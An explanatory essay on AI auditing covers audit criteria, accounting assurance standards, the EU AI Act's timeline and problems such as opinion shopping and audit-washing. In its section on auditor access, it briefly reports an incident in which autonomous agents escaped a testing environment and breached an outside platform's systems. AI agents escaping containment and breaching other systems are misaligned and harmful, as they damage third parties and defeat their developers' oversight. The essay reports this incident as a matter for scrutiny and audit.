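# Public audit criteria for AI systems and the difficulty of auditing against the EU AI Act

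## What an AI audit is and what it measures against

In an AI audit, someone gathers evidence about an AI system, or the organisation behind it, and compares that evidence with a stated requirement. For example, if a rule requires employers to tell job applicants about a program that ranks them, an auditor might check whether an employer has done so. Governments on both sides of the Atlantic now write such audits into law, and AI developers invite outsiders to carry them out.

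Auditing comes from older fields, mainly accounting, and the word "audit" has taken on a looser meaning in AI. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents for audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together, and kept 58. Nearly two-thirds of those proposed a new way of auditing instead of applying an existing one, and the proposals ranged from scorecards to plug-ins and mobile apps. Davis and colleagues compare this with aircraft certification, where the auditor is independent and external, the process follows a standard, and requirements for the whole aircraft are tested on the whole aircraft. Much of what is called AI auditing lacks such conditions, including independence. Their sample covers only one part of the field, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

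*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable models. It defines an audit more tightly, as a systematic process in which a qualified party uses evidence to establish whether an organisation's statements are accurate, or whether the organisation meets the standards that apply to it. The purpose is assurance, meaning justified confidence for people who cannot check for themselves.

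### The parts of an audit

Accountants have described the parts of an audit more fully than anyone else. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes rules that auditors follow in many countries. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers examinations of things other than past financial results, such as a greenhouse gas statement or a company's compliance with a law. The accompanying framework lists five elements that all these examinations share with an audit of accounts: three separate parties, a subject, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a written report.

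Suppose a furniture maker publishes accounts that show a profit of two million euros for the year. The company is responsible for those accounts, so it is the auditee. An accounting firm is the auditor. A bank considering a loan will read the audit report, so it is an intended user. The subject of the audit is the company's financial performance and position. The criteria are the International Financial Reporting Standards, published rules that determine, among other things, the year in which a sale is counted.

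The auditor gathers evidence by reading contracts, asking other banks to confirm balances, recalculating totals and watching staff count the stock. If the company recorded a sale in December that belongs in January under the standards, the accounts contain a misstatement, which is a difference between the stated figure and the correct figure under the criteria. The misstatement is material if it could reasonably influence the bank's decision. The auditor then gives an opinion, for instance that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's position under the named standards.

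Without accounting rules, a financial auditor could still read a company's contracts and count its chairs, but could not find a misstatement, because nothing would determine what the company's figures should be.

An auditor's opinion can give reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to state a positive conclusion. Limited assurance requires less work, and the auditor reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material misstatement. Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because auditors test samples, rely on judgement and mostly work with evidence that is persuasive but not conclusive.

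An auditor can either measure the subject or check someone else's measurements. In the furniture maker's case, the auditor checked figures that the company had drawn up. In what the IAASB calls a direct engagement, the auditor measures the subject against the criteria itself. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, draw the same distinction for AI audits, between an auditor who tests the system and one who checks the tests that the auditee has already run. They prefer checking, partly because it saves work where the company has its own testing team, and partly because auditors who run the tests may lack the distance to judge them. They concede that direct testing may guard better against rubber-stamping, which matters a good deal when the auditee has chosen what to test.

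### Who examines, and with what access

In an internal audit, an organisation examines itself, using its own staff or contractors who lack strong safeguards against conflicts of interest. Lam and colleagues give the example of the model evaluations that the US Federal Reserve requires of banks. Such audits can catch faults before a product reaches anyone. However, *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) points out that organisations rarely share the results, which outsiders tend not to regard as independent.

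In a borderline case, the managers under scrutiny and the board that reads the report belong to the same organisation. *The five elements*, guidance from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), allows this. The board can then get assurance about its managers, but a customer or a rejected job applicant gets very little.

In an external audit with access, an independent party can see the system, the records or both. The auditor can be independent even when the auditee pays, as is normal in finance. Lam and colleagues accept the same arrangement for AI if there are strict safeguards. They discuss measures such as banning auditors from selling other services to the same client and making them legally liable for false assurance. Government inspectors also count as external auditors, as when the US Food and Drug Administration inspects a drug maker.

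Journalists and researchers also investigate AI systems from outside, without the owner's cooperation. The best-known case is the investigation by ProPublica, a US news organisation, of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica reported that the program was biased against Black defendants. Verma and colleagues call this investigation an audit, but Lam and colleagues do not, because the investigators lacked formal access to the system. The disagreement matters because the two kinds of work have different requirements. An outside investigation succeeds if it exposes one serious flaw and shames the owner into fixing it, whereas an audit that ends in a certificate has to cover everything in the criteria, including areas where nothing turns out to be wrong, and few outsiders could do that from public records.

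Auditors get varying degrees of access, and at the leading AI companies it is often limited. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that most third-party assessments of these companies still rely on public information and publicly available products. When developers do give auditors more access, they usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public seldom sees.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation of a recent incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven questions agreed in advance. Even on site, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

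How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far each could see into the audited model, how many queries it could make, and how much computing capacity it had. When the task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, tested on 1,650 small classifiers, queries and computing capacity helped more than seeing inside the model. Access to the model's internals was decisive when the task was to catch a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Both tasks were simulations with small models, and the relative value of these resources could differ in a real audit. Even so, an auditor with limited access may be able to estimate a fairness statistic but unable to tell whether the auditee supplied honest data.

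### Findings and lists

An audit, as Lam and colleagues use the word, produces a finding that others can act on, such as a pass or a fail, while a risk or impact assessment produces an open-ended list of what might go wrong, usually ranked and with reasons. People often speak of the two as if they were the same.

An impact assessment of the program that ranks job applicants might record that older applicants could lose out, that rejected candidates cannot learn why, and that recruiters may defer to the score even when they doubt it. There is no pass or fail result for such a list, and a longer one may only mean that the assessor was more careful. An auditor asks a narrower question with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the employer told applicants that a program would score them.

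If a law requires an organisation to carry out an impact assessment, an auditor can check whether it did so. This check can establish whether the assessment took place, but it does not by itself show that the risks the assessment identified are tolerable.

### The EU AI Act and two other laws

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes the four levels of risk into which the Act sorts AI systems. The Act bans nine practices at the highest level, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk systems, the next level down, must meet the strictest requirements. Limited-risk systems mainly face transparency rules, and the Act leaves the remaining systems, which are the great majority, largely unregulated. It has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, such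 as the large language models behind chatbots.

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It can be a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. Or it can be used for one of the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, which include sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan.

Eight articles contain the main demands on the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market. Under *Article 9* in the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider must manage risk throughout the system's life, reduce the remaining risk to a level that "is judged to be acceptable", and test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. Article 10 requires data of adequate quality for training and testing. Article 11 requires technical documentation that lets authorities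 assess compliance. Under Articles 12 to 14, the system must keep logs, come with adequate information for the organisations that use it, and allow human oversight.

*Article 15*, in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Act, also requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". *Article 17*, in the Commission's text, requires the provider to keep a quality management system of written policies and procedures on thirteen matters, from design control and data handling to incident reports and the responsibilities of management. A conformity assessment then establishes whether the AI system meets the requirements. Either an outside organisation or the provider itself carries out the assessment.

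None of these eight articles applies yet. They were due to take effect for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date the EU adopted an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, and postponed them. The recitals give the reasons: technical standards and other guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise the rules. A shortage of yardsticks thus helped to delay the law itself. The main steps, which the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline tracks in its October 2026 update, are these:

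| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on outside assessment bodies, general-purpose models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, apart from the high-risk duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
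| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in Annex I products |

Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin will mostly be exempt from them unless their design changes significantly. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030, according to the operative text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For some years, an auditor could therefore encounter two similar hiring tools, of which only the newer is bound by Articles 9 to 15.

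Two further laws put AI audits into practice. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires an independent bias audit of automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks of their services and to undergo audits.

Under all three laws, somebody has to judge a system or a company against a legal text. Accountants accept this in principle, and the IAASB lists the applicable law among the possible criteria for a compliance report and gives a model opinion that an entity "has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law". But its framework bars auditors from using vague descriptions of expectations as criteria, because a conclusion without suitable criteria is open to individual interpretation. Even when criteria are precise, examiners still have to choose among them.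 One may judge customer satisfaction by the complaints a company resolves and another by repeat purchases within three months, and the same company can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number. What requirements must audit criteria meet for an audit result to be meaningful, and can a law meet them?

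## What counts as an audit criterion

An auditor judging an employer's ranking program against a law has to break the law down into conditions that can be checked against evidence. Lam and colleagues call these conditions audit criteria and define them as "verifiable or observable conditions that must be jointly satisfied" before a system counts as compliant with a law or standard. Each criterion must also let the auditor form an unambiguous opinion on whether the system satisfies it, using evidence obtainable during the audit. The normative framework is the law, standard or policy whose requirements the criteria express.

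An auditor must be able to check an audit criterion against evidence, which rules out many statements that are clear and either true or false. For example, an auditor with a few weeks and a log of last year's decisions cannot establish that "the program will never reject an applicant because of her accent." "The employer keeps every applicant's score for two years" works as a criterion, because the auditor can pick some applicants from 18 months ago and ask for their scores.

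A system must meet every criterion to comply, so meeting nine out of ten is not enough. On a scorecard, by contrast, good documentation can make up for poor accuracy. If the list of criteria omits a legal duty, a system that breaks the law can pass, and if it adds a condition that the law does not impose, a lawful system can fail. Lam and colleagues want the criteria to be "minimally necessary and jointly sufficient", but their own criteria for New York City's hiring law go beyond its text. For example, they require someone at the company to be accountable for bias because they consider this a precondition for a rigorous bias analysis.

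### The criterion audit

Lam and colleagues build a form of audit around such criteria and call it the criterion audit. An independent outsider evaluates an algorithmic system to determine whether it meets the requirements of a normative framework. The audit has four distinguishing features:

- The criteria are standardised and public, so that readers of the report can see what the auditor judged the system against.
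- The audit measures compliance with a normative framework, or gives assurance against it. This narrow scope makes it easier to compare one audit with another.
- The auditors have standardised training and accreditation, and they follow professional rules on ethics and quality.
- The public can see the results, at least in a restricted form that protects security and trade secrets but still lets a reader understand whether the system complies.

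In 2024 this was mostly a proposal. Most AI auditors published neither their results nor their procedures, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients. Training programmes for auditors had only begun to appear.

The audit itself has five steps. Applied to the program that ranks job applicants, they would go roughly like this:

1. **Scoping.** The auditor learns what the system does and how the company uses it, through a questionnaire or interviews. Useful questions would be which jobs the program covers, whether recruiters can change its settings and whether anyone has tested it for bias.
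2. **Submission of documents.** The company sends evidence for each criterion. The auditor reads it, asks for more where necessary and forms a provisional opinion.
3. **Verification.** The auditor checks that the evidence is true, for example by examining communication logs or by watching staff repeat a calculation. Only then does the auditor reach a final opinion.
4. **Publication.** In a public report, the auditor states whether the system met each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The company may read the report beforehand, but only to point out factual errors or important omissions.
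5. **Certification.** The system receives a certificate that records the outcome, such as a pass or a fail.

These steps assume that the auditor checks the company's own tests. Lam and colleagues prefer this to direct testing, though they also allow a mixture. An auditor who tests the program directly can apply a criterion about the program itself, such as "the program recommends women and men at rates within five percentage points of each other". If the auditor verifies the company's evidence instead, the criteria will mostly be about the company's work, such as "the company explains why its test data suit the jobs in question". A company could meet criteria about its work by carefully testing a program that performs badly, unless another criterion sets a limit on the result.

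Everyone who wrote the framework worked for BABL AI, which has used it since 2022 to perform bias audits under the New York law. They disclose this and acknowledge that the wide adoption of audits is in their commercial interest. That interest is a reason for caution about their claim that criterion audits are efficient and easy to scale, for which they offer no measurements. Their definition of a criterion is less suspect because it closely resembles what accountants had already required for years.

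### Suitable criteria

Before accepting an engagement under the IAASB's ISAE 3000, an auditor must determine whether the criteria are suitable. Suitable criteria have five characteristics, which the table applies to two invented statements about the ranking program.

| Characteristic | "The system shall be fair" | "The company shall state the source, date and group sizes of its test dataset" |
|---|---|---|
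| **Relevance:** the result helps intended users to decide | Weak. Users care about fairness, but the word "fair" alone gives them little to act on | Partial. An employer can see whether the test data resemble its own applicants |
| **Completeness:** the result omits nothing that could reasonably affect users' decisions | Unclear, because nobody can list what the statement covers | Fails on its own, because users learn nothing about how the program performed |
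| **Reliability:** different auditors get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances | Fails, because auditors can choose conflicting definitions | Passes, because auditors who read the same file should agree |
| **Neutrality:** the result is free from bias | Fails if the company can pick the definition that favours it | Passes, because the company must disclose the same facts whether or not they flatter it |
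| **Understandability:** intended users can understand the result | Fails, because readers will understand "fair" differently | Passes, if the report names the groups |

The word "fair" makes a criterion unreliable because two auditors can both calculate correctly and reach opposite verdicts. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. The program recommends 30 men and 20 women, all of them qualified. One auditor compares recommendation rates, finds 30% for men and 20% for women, and fails the program. Another looks only at qualified applicants, finds that the program recommended half of them in each group, and passes it.

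Lam and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about how to quantify fairness, and that whoever writes the criteria has to decide how to handle that disagreement. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) presents a similar view from the perspective of practising auditors. It reports the conclusions of a University of Tokyo study group that included members of the accounting firm Deloitte. The group lists fairness, transparency and safety among its "proof propositions", the topics an AI audit should address, and adds that the parties need to agree on a definition of fairness beforehand.

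The statement about the dataset has a different weakness. A company could meet it by truthfully reporting that it tested the program in 2009 on ten men and two women from a single office. The statement is precise enough that every auditor would agree the company had met it, but they still wouldn't know whether the program works. Further criteria would need to set a minimum size for each group, a maximum age for the data and a limit on the result.

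Suitability also depends on the reader. The IAASB notes that criteria for reporting to a regulator may not suit a broader group of users. An inventory of the company's test files might satisfy a regulator but would mean little to a rejected applicant.

If a law prescribes the criteria, an auditor may presume that they are suitable unless something indicates otherwise. The same goes for criteria from recognised expert bodies that follow a transparent process, as long as the criteria are relevant to the users. But the IAASB rules out vague descriptions of expectations, so a word like "appropriate" with no further guidance could itself indicate that the criteria are unsuitable.

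An auditor who finds the criteria unsuitable at the outset, and cannot get them changed, must refuse the engagement unless a law requires it. If a law does require it, the auditor may not claim in the report to have followed ISAE 3000. A legislature can therefore make auditors do work that does not meet their own profession's standard. If the auditor discovers the problem after starting work, they must consider withdrawing, and if they stay on, they cannot give a clean opinion. Offering only limited assurance does not solve the problem, because criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance.

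If a law contains one precise duty and one vague duty, the auditor may still be able to narrow the audit to the precise one and make clear that the report does not cover the whole law. But the omitted duty may be the one that matters most to the public.

The intended users must also be able to see the criteria. The IAASB is more permissive than Lam and colleagues, who require public criteria. Under ISAE 3000, it can be enough to set them out in the audit report, or to share them only with a limited group, such as the parties to a contract.

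### From a principle to a test

Several other things in an audit can be mistaken for criteria. A company's commitment to fair hiring, for example, is a principle. It gives staff a goal, but evidence alone could not show that the company had failed to meet it.

Suppose a law requires employers to take "appropriate measures" against discrimination by hiring software. A court can enforce this legal requirement, and it binds employers even if nobody has yet worked out which measures are enough.

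The company decides to track a metric, the difference between the percentages of male and female applicants whom the program recommends. Last year the difference was seven percentage points, which is neither a pass nor a fail until someone sets a limit. A criterion sets that limit, along with the period and the people it covers. The company fails the criterion "For all applications in the past 12 months, the difference is no more than five percentage points."

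To keep the difference down, a manager reviews it every month and suspends the program if it exceeds four points. This is a control, meaning something the company does to limit a risk. An audit criterion can be about a control, such as "a named manager reviews the difference every month and records the decision". But the company could hold every review and still exceed the five-point limit, or hold no reviews and stay within it by luck. A reader who learns only that the company "passed on fairness" cannot tell whether the auditor examined the reviews or the difference itself.

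The auditor then recalculates the difference from the program's raw logs. This is a test procedure, and the criterion would remain the same if the auditor instead watched the company's analyst repeat the calculation.

In this example, the hardest step is turning the legal requirement into a criterion, because somebody has to choose a limit of five percentage points instead of three or ten. A statistician can calculate how many applicants each limit would affect, and an auditor can check whether the company stays within the chosen one, but neither kind of expertise determines how large a difference the law should tolerate.

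### Criteria and auditing standards

Financial auditors work with two sets of rules. The criteria come from accounting rules, such as the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) in the furniture maker's case or generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP) in the United States. Auditing standards govern the auditor's conduct, such as how to plan the work and how much evidence to collect. They include the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs) and, in the United States, generally accepted auditing standards (GAAS).

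Both sets of rules appear in *AS 3101*, a standard on audit reports from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies. An auditor may give a clean opinion only if the audit followed the board's standards and the accounts conform to the applicable accounting framework. In the model report, the auditor names the accounting framework in the opinion and the auditing standards in a separate section on the basis for that opinion.

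Lam and colleagues twice confuse accounting standards with auditing standards. They write that financial audits check whether accounts conform to "generally accepted accounting standards (GAAS)", although the abbreviation normally refers to auditing standards. They also credit IFRS to the IAASB, but according to the IFRS Foundation, the similarly named International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) develops them. The IAASB's terms of reference list standards for auditing, reviews, other assurance work, related services and quality management, but no accounting standards.

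The slips barely affect the criterion audit, which has separate features for public criteria and the auditor's professional standards. But they show how easily the two can be confused, which matters when someone complains that AI audits "lack standards". The complaint could mean either that nobody has agreed on what an AI system must satisfy or that nobody has agreed on how an AI auditor should work.

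Two auditors who share the five-point criterion but have no auditing standard may reach different verdicts on the same program, because one might recalculate the difference from raw logs while the other accepts a slide from the company's sales team. If they instead had a strict auditing standard but no criterion beyond "fair", both would work from the raw logs and document every step, but they might still disagree, as in the example of the 200 applicants.

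The gap in auditing standards seems easier to fill. Lam and colleagues propose that AI auditors borrow from finance, which already has standards on audit evidence, the risk of material misstatement and quality management in audit firms. Non-accountants can also use ISAE 3000 if they meet equally demanding rules on ethics and quality control. But AI auditors cannot borrow criteria in the same way, because no accounting rule sets how accurate a ranking program should be.

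### Judgement and yes-or-no answers

Lam and colleagues want an unambiguous opinion on every criterion, yet they describe critical judgement as a fundamental feature of their method. Some of their detailed criteria leave a lot to the auditor's judgement. For one of them, the auditor must decide whether the company assessed its risks "in a sufficiently rigorous manner". On a strict reading, that wording looks much like the vague expectations that the IAASB excludes.

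Financial auditors routinely make comparable judgements. A furniture maker has to estimate how much of the money its customers owe will never be paid, and the auditor has to decide whether the estimate is reasonable. The PCAOB requires most auditors of listed companies to report "critical audit matters", which concern material items and involved "especially challenging, subjective, or complex auditor judgment". The auditor explains why each matter was difficult and how the audit dealt with it. The board expects at least one such matter in most audits. Reporting these matters does not change the opinion on the accounts as a whole. A yes-or-no answer can therefore rest on a difficult judgement, provided that readers can see what made it difficult.

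It also matters whether other auditors would reach the same answer. Reliable criteria need only produce "reasonably consistent" results among what ICAEW calls "similarly qualified practitioners". Giving two trained auditors the same file on the same program and comparing their answers would test this. Lam and colleagues instead tested whether their criteria were applicable, using public information about hiring systems. They concede that AI auditors have few training resources and largely learn to make judgement calls on the job. Until that improves, a phrase such as "sufficiently rigorous" is likely to produce more disagreement among AI auditors than a comparable phrase would among accountants, who share a training and a long record of past cases.

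The criteria's writers can reduce disagreement among auditors by splitting a broad phrase into parts. For example, they could define a "sufficiently rigorous" risk assessment as one that covers every group on a list, rates likelihood and severity separately, and gives a reason for each rating. But a company could then satisfy every part with a thoughtless document. Lam and colleagues see this danger in the underlying law as well, where overly restrictive requirements turn the audit into a checklist and overly broad ones make it ineffective.

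Audit criteria should probably specify what can be set in advance, such as dates and group sizes, and leave the auditor to judge whether the company's reasons make sense. The auditor should then have to explain that judgement. Under ISAE 3000, auditors already record their reasoning on all significant matters that call for professional judgement, but they do so in working papers that the public does not normally see.

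### Pass, fail and the outcomes in between

Even with good criteria, an auditor may find a problem in one part of an otherwise sound system, or may not get enough evidence to decide. Financial auditors have a fixed set of opinions for such cases. An unqualified opinion is equivalent to a pass, and PCAOB's *AS 3105* defines the three alternatives. In a qualified opinion, the auditor finds the accounts fair except for a stated matter. In an adverse opinion, the auditor finds that they are not fair. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion.

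The IAASB has the same four outcomes for audits outside finance. The choice among the three alternatives depends on what went wrong and how far it extends:

| | Material, but limited in its effects | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a departure from the criteria | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer |

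Suppose the ranking program covers eight types of job and the company has tested it properly for seven. An auditor might give a qualified opinion that makes an exception for the eighth. If the company has tested none of them, the auditor would give an adverse opinion. If the company refuses to hand over any test records, the auditor cannot tell whether it has met the criteria and would disclaim an opinion.

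Disclaimers are important where auditees control access. Under the PCAOB's rules, an auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when the client's restrictions significantly limit the audit. The researchers who investigated OpenAI's escaped agents could not query the main model. Without the option to disclaim, an auditor in that position would have to guess or stay silent. The company might then benefit from refusing access, since readers could easily mistake silence for a clean result.

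A qualified opinion must contain "except" or "exception". Auditors may not use softer phrases such as "subject to", which the PCAOB considers neither clear nor forceful enough. The required wording lets a bank reading the report see at once that something is wrong.

The intermediate outcomes are hard to reconcile with the idea that a system must satisfy all the criteria. On that definition, a company that forgot to date one of its twenty datasets fails, just like a company whose program rejects every woman. Accountants avoid this result by asking whether an error is material, which depends on its size, how much the item matters to the particular company, and how many other figures the error affects. An AI auditor needs a similar rule, written down before the audit starts. Otherwise the auditor will either fail companies over minor errors or quietly decide which failures to overlook.

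Lam and colleagues found no widely adopted set of outcomes for AI audits. They warn that even a pass or fail may be hard to interpret until the field agrees on what each should mean. Among the regulations they discuss, only the rules for audits under the EU's Digital Services Act define the possible outcomes, which are "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative". New York City's hiring law does not require a tool to pass its audit.

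## Arguments for and against one shared set of criteria

The IAASB lets an auditor use criteria written for a single audit and shown only to its readers, whereas Lam and colleagues want criteria that all auditors share and anyone can read. Four claims support their demand:

1. People can compare audit results only if the auditors measured against the same conditions.
2. Readers can interpret a result only if they can see the conditions.
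3. If auditors write their own criteria, companies can shop for the easiest.
4. Without an agreed yardstick, nobody can hold an auditor or an auditee liable for false assurance.

Whether auditors share criteria is a separate question from whether those criteria are public. Ten auditors could use the same secret list, or one auditor could publish a list that nobody else uses.

### How auditors have chosen their criteria

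In the early 2020s, most AI auditors put together their own methods. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) reports a survey of 152 people in and around the field and interviews with ten of its leading figures. Of the survey respondents, 56 had worked on an audit. Only 7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. About two-thirds checked whether a system met legal requirements, and about half checked whether people could report harm or appeal against a decision. The survey is dated, since it predates the AI Act, and most respondents were in the United States.

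For the master's thesis *Auditing Artificial Intelligence* (Delft University of Technology, 2023), Sewandono interviewed three auditors at a Big Four accountancy firm in the Netherlands. Each had worked on about three AI audits. They picked questions from several published frameworks for each client and had trouble deciding which questions were relevant.

Three people at one firm are a very small sample, but the thesis also compares the frameworks themselves. Sewandono collected 14 frameworks with 595 questions in total, ranging from seven questions in the shortest to 135 in the longest. By Sewandono's count, 19% of the questions in a checklist from an EU expert group concerned fairness, against about 1% in the risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute. A client's audit could therefore be quite different depending on which framework the auditor used.

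*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) catalogued 390 tools for AI audits. Nearly half were for setting or managing standards, including 75 statements of principle. Even with this guidance available, many of the 35 practitioners interviewed for the paper, at 24 organisations, wanted standardised frameworks. Some found the existing ones too vague, while others thought they dealt too narrowly with fairness. An auditor at a civil society group asked, "What are we auditing for?" The researchers recruited interviewees mainly through their own professional networks, so the sample may not represent the field.

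Researchers' proposals vary just as much. In 2026, Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents and counted 33 different qualities for an audit to assess, with an average of seven per document. Fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. The searches ended in November 2024 and left out standards from ISO and IEEE, two large standards bodies. Since most of the documents are proposals, the figures reflect research more than what auditors do now.

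### Comparing results

Two companies that screen job applicants, pymetrics and HireVue, both hired outside auditors. As Costanza-Chock and colleagues describe, the auditors of pymetrics examined its code and tested the system on deliberately biased data. HireVue's auditors read its documentation and interviewed people inside and outside the company. An employer choosing between the two products could not have used these audits to tell which was fairer, because the auditors had examined different things.

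However, auditors often need to ask different questions about different systems. For a program that ranks applicants, an auditor might compare how often it recommends men and women. The same test would make little sense for a program that looks for melanoma, because the disease may be more common in one group than in another. An auditor would instead want to know how many cancers the program misses in each group. Even within one sector, somebody has to choose among conflicting measures of fairness, as in the example of the 200 applicants.

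This objection defeats the argument for a single list covering all AI systems, but most of the case for comparability still holds. Employers choose between hiring programs, so they would benefit if all of those programs had to meet the same conditions. A melanoma program need not share a fairness test with a hiring program, because hospitals do not choose between the two.

Shared criteria would still not guarantee a fair comparison. One hiring program could pass an audit using data from applicants for nursing jobs, and another could pass using data from applicants for engineering jobs, but each might fail on the other's data. The criteria would also have to cover the test data.

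### Publishing the criteria and the danger of gaming

The public has often seen little of how AI audits were done or what they found. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven supplied some documentation and four linked to results. HireVue put its audit report behind a non-disclosure agreement, and critics accused the company of misrepresenting what the auditors had found. Outsiders cannot settle such a dispute without seeing the criteria or the report.

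But a company that can read the criteria can also work around them. For example, it could keep the recommendation rates for men and women within five points of each other by recommending extra women for jobs it does not intend to fill. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that companies could "reverse engineer" their criteria, but they do not regard this as an immediate concern and give no evidence for that view.

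It makes more sense to publish the criterion and withhold parts of the test procedure than to keep the criterion secret, because a company has to know what it must achieve. The auditor could announce the five-point limit but not which jobs or months it will sample. A journalist interviewed by Ojewale and colleagues had a related worry about online platforms, which often vet researchers' plans before giving them data. The journalist feared that the platforms would then share only what suited them.

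If the criterion measures the wrong thing, though, unannounced sampling will only confirm that the company has achieved the wrong thing. In the example, the writers of the criterion would have to change it to count recommendations only for jobs that the company later filled.

### Opinion shopping and box-ticking

If one auditor fails programs with a difference of more than five points and another allows ten, a company whose program shows a difference of seven has a reason to hire the lenient one. Accountants call this opinion shopping. Lam and colleagues think AI auditing is especially vulnerable to it, because almost nothing stops auditors from making their audits easy to pass to win clients. An auditor with strict rules on independence may lose business to a rival that does the legal minimum.

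*Outsider Oversight* (2022), which draws lessons from audits outside AI, describes auditors whose judgement suffered because the auditee chose, paid or employed them. Similarly, a civil society auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that companies usually give access to their AI systems to people who are willing to say nice things about the technology.

A shared five-point limit would end the shopping in this example, but not all shopping. In finance, where the practice got its name, companies already share accounting rules, yet a company can still look for an auditor who will be lenient about a doubtful estimate. AI auditors who all had to decide whether a risk assessment was "sufficiently rigorous" could compete on leniency in the same way. One safeguard Lam and colleagues mention is having the government select the auditor. That would work even where the criteria leave room for judgement,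 because the company would have no say in who audits it.

The writers of criteria could instead leave less to judgement, but then the audit may turn into box-ticking. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, has studied this tendency for decades. Verma and colleagues quote his description of an audit as "an active process of making things auditable". Organisations change their work so that it leaves evidence an auditor will accept. For example, a company might appoint someone to take minutes at fairness meetings before it appoints anyone to repair the program. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power answers critics of his earlier work with a model in which the audit trail helps to shape the organisation.

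Some existing frameworks would encourage this. Sewandono linked 47% of the questions in NIST's framework to documentation, and 40% of those in capAI, a University of Oxford procedure for assessing conformity with the AI Act. If a government made either list compulsory, a company could satisfy much of it with well-kept documents.

The risk that shared criteria become a paperwork exercise depends on what they require. A criterion about results, such as a maximum difference of five points, is harder to satisfy with documents alone, because good paperwork cannot reduce a measured difference of seven. Even a plain checklist can help beginners. An interviewee at a large technology company told Ojewale and colleagues that a checklist is not the right answer, but also that many organisations do not know where to start.

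### Audit-washing and the regress of mistrust

A weak audit can do more harm than no audit, because the company can use it to reassure others. Goodman and Trehu call this audit-washing in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*. The company gets credit for being audited, while a poor audit, or one without clear standards, hides or even excuses problems.

One of Goodman and Trehu's examples involves the US Federal Trade Commission, which often requires companies that settle privacy cases to obtain an outside assessment. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, but in the same period the company lost several court rulings, including in cases that suggested it had broken federal wiretapping law. Goodman and Trehu explain that such assessments measure a company against its own goals rather than third-party standards. The example therefore supports the case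 for an outside standard fairly directly.

Their longer case study gives more mixed support. In 2018 Facebook, now Meta, commissioned an audit of its civil rights record. The auditors published an 89-page final report in 2020 that criticised the company severely. But they had no predetermined standard, and nothing obliged Facebook to act. Its chief operating officer said the company would not make every change they called for. Shared criteria could have defined what counted as failing the audit, but they could not have made Facebook act on the result. This lack of obligation was common at the time. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 28 of the 43 auditors who answered a question about unmet needs lacked a commitment from auditees to fix problems within a set time.

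Once people learn that audits can mislead, they start to ask who checks the auditors. Power calls the result a regress of mistrust. The public relies on an auditor because it does not trust the company, but the auditor also needs checking, and so does whoever checks the auditor. Lam and colleagues argue that secrecy worsens this regress because outsiders cannot measure whether an audit worked.

Public criteria reduce how much readers must take on trust, but they don't remove the need to trust the auditor. A reader can judge whether a five-point limit is sensible, but still has to take the auditor's word that the difference was four points. In finance, a public body oversees the auditors, and in practice the chain of checking ends there. AI auditors seemed unenthusiastic about similar arrangements in 2022, when respondents to a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues ranked formal accreditation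 of auditors among their lowest priorities for regulation.

Openness seems to go with a good reputation. Every individual that multiple respondents named as "best in class" had published at least one audit. This may only mean that people who publish are better known.

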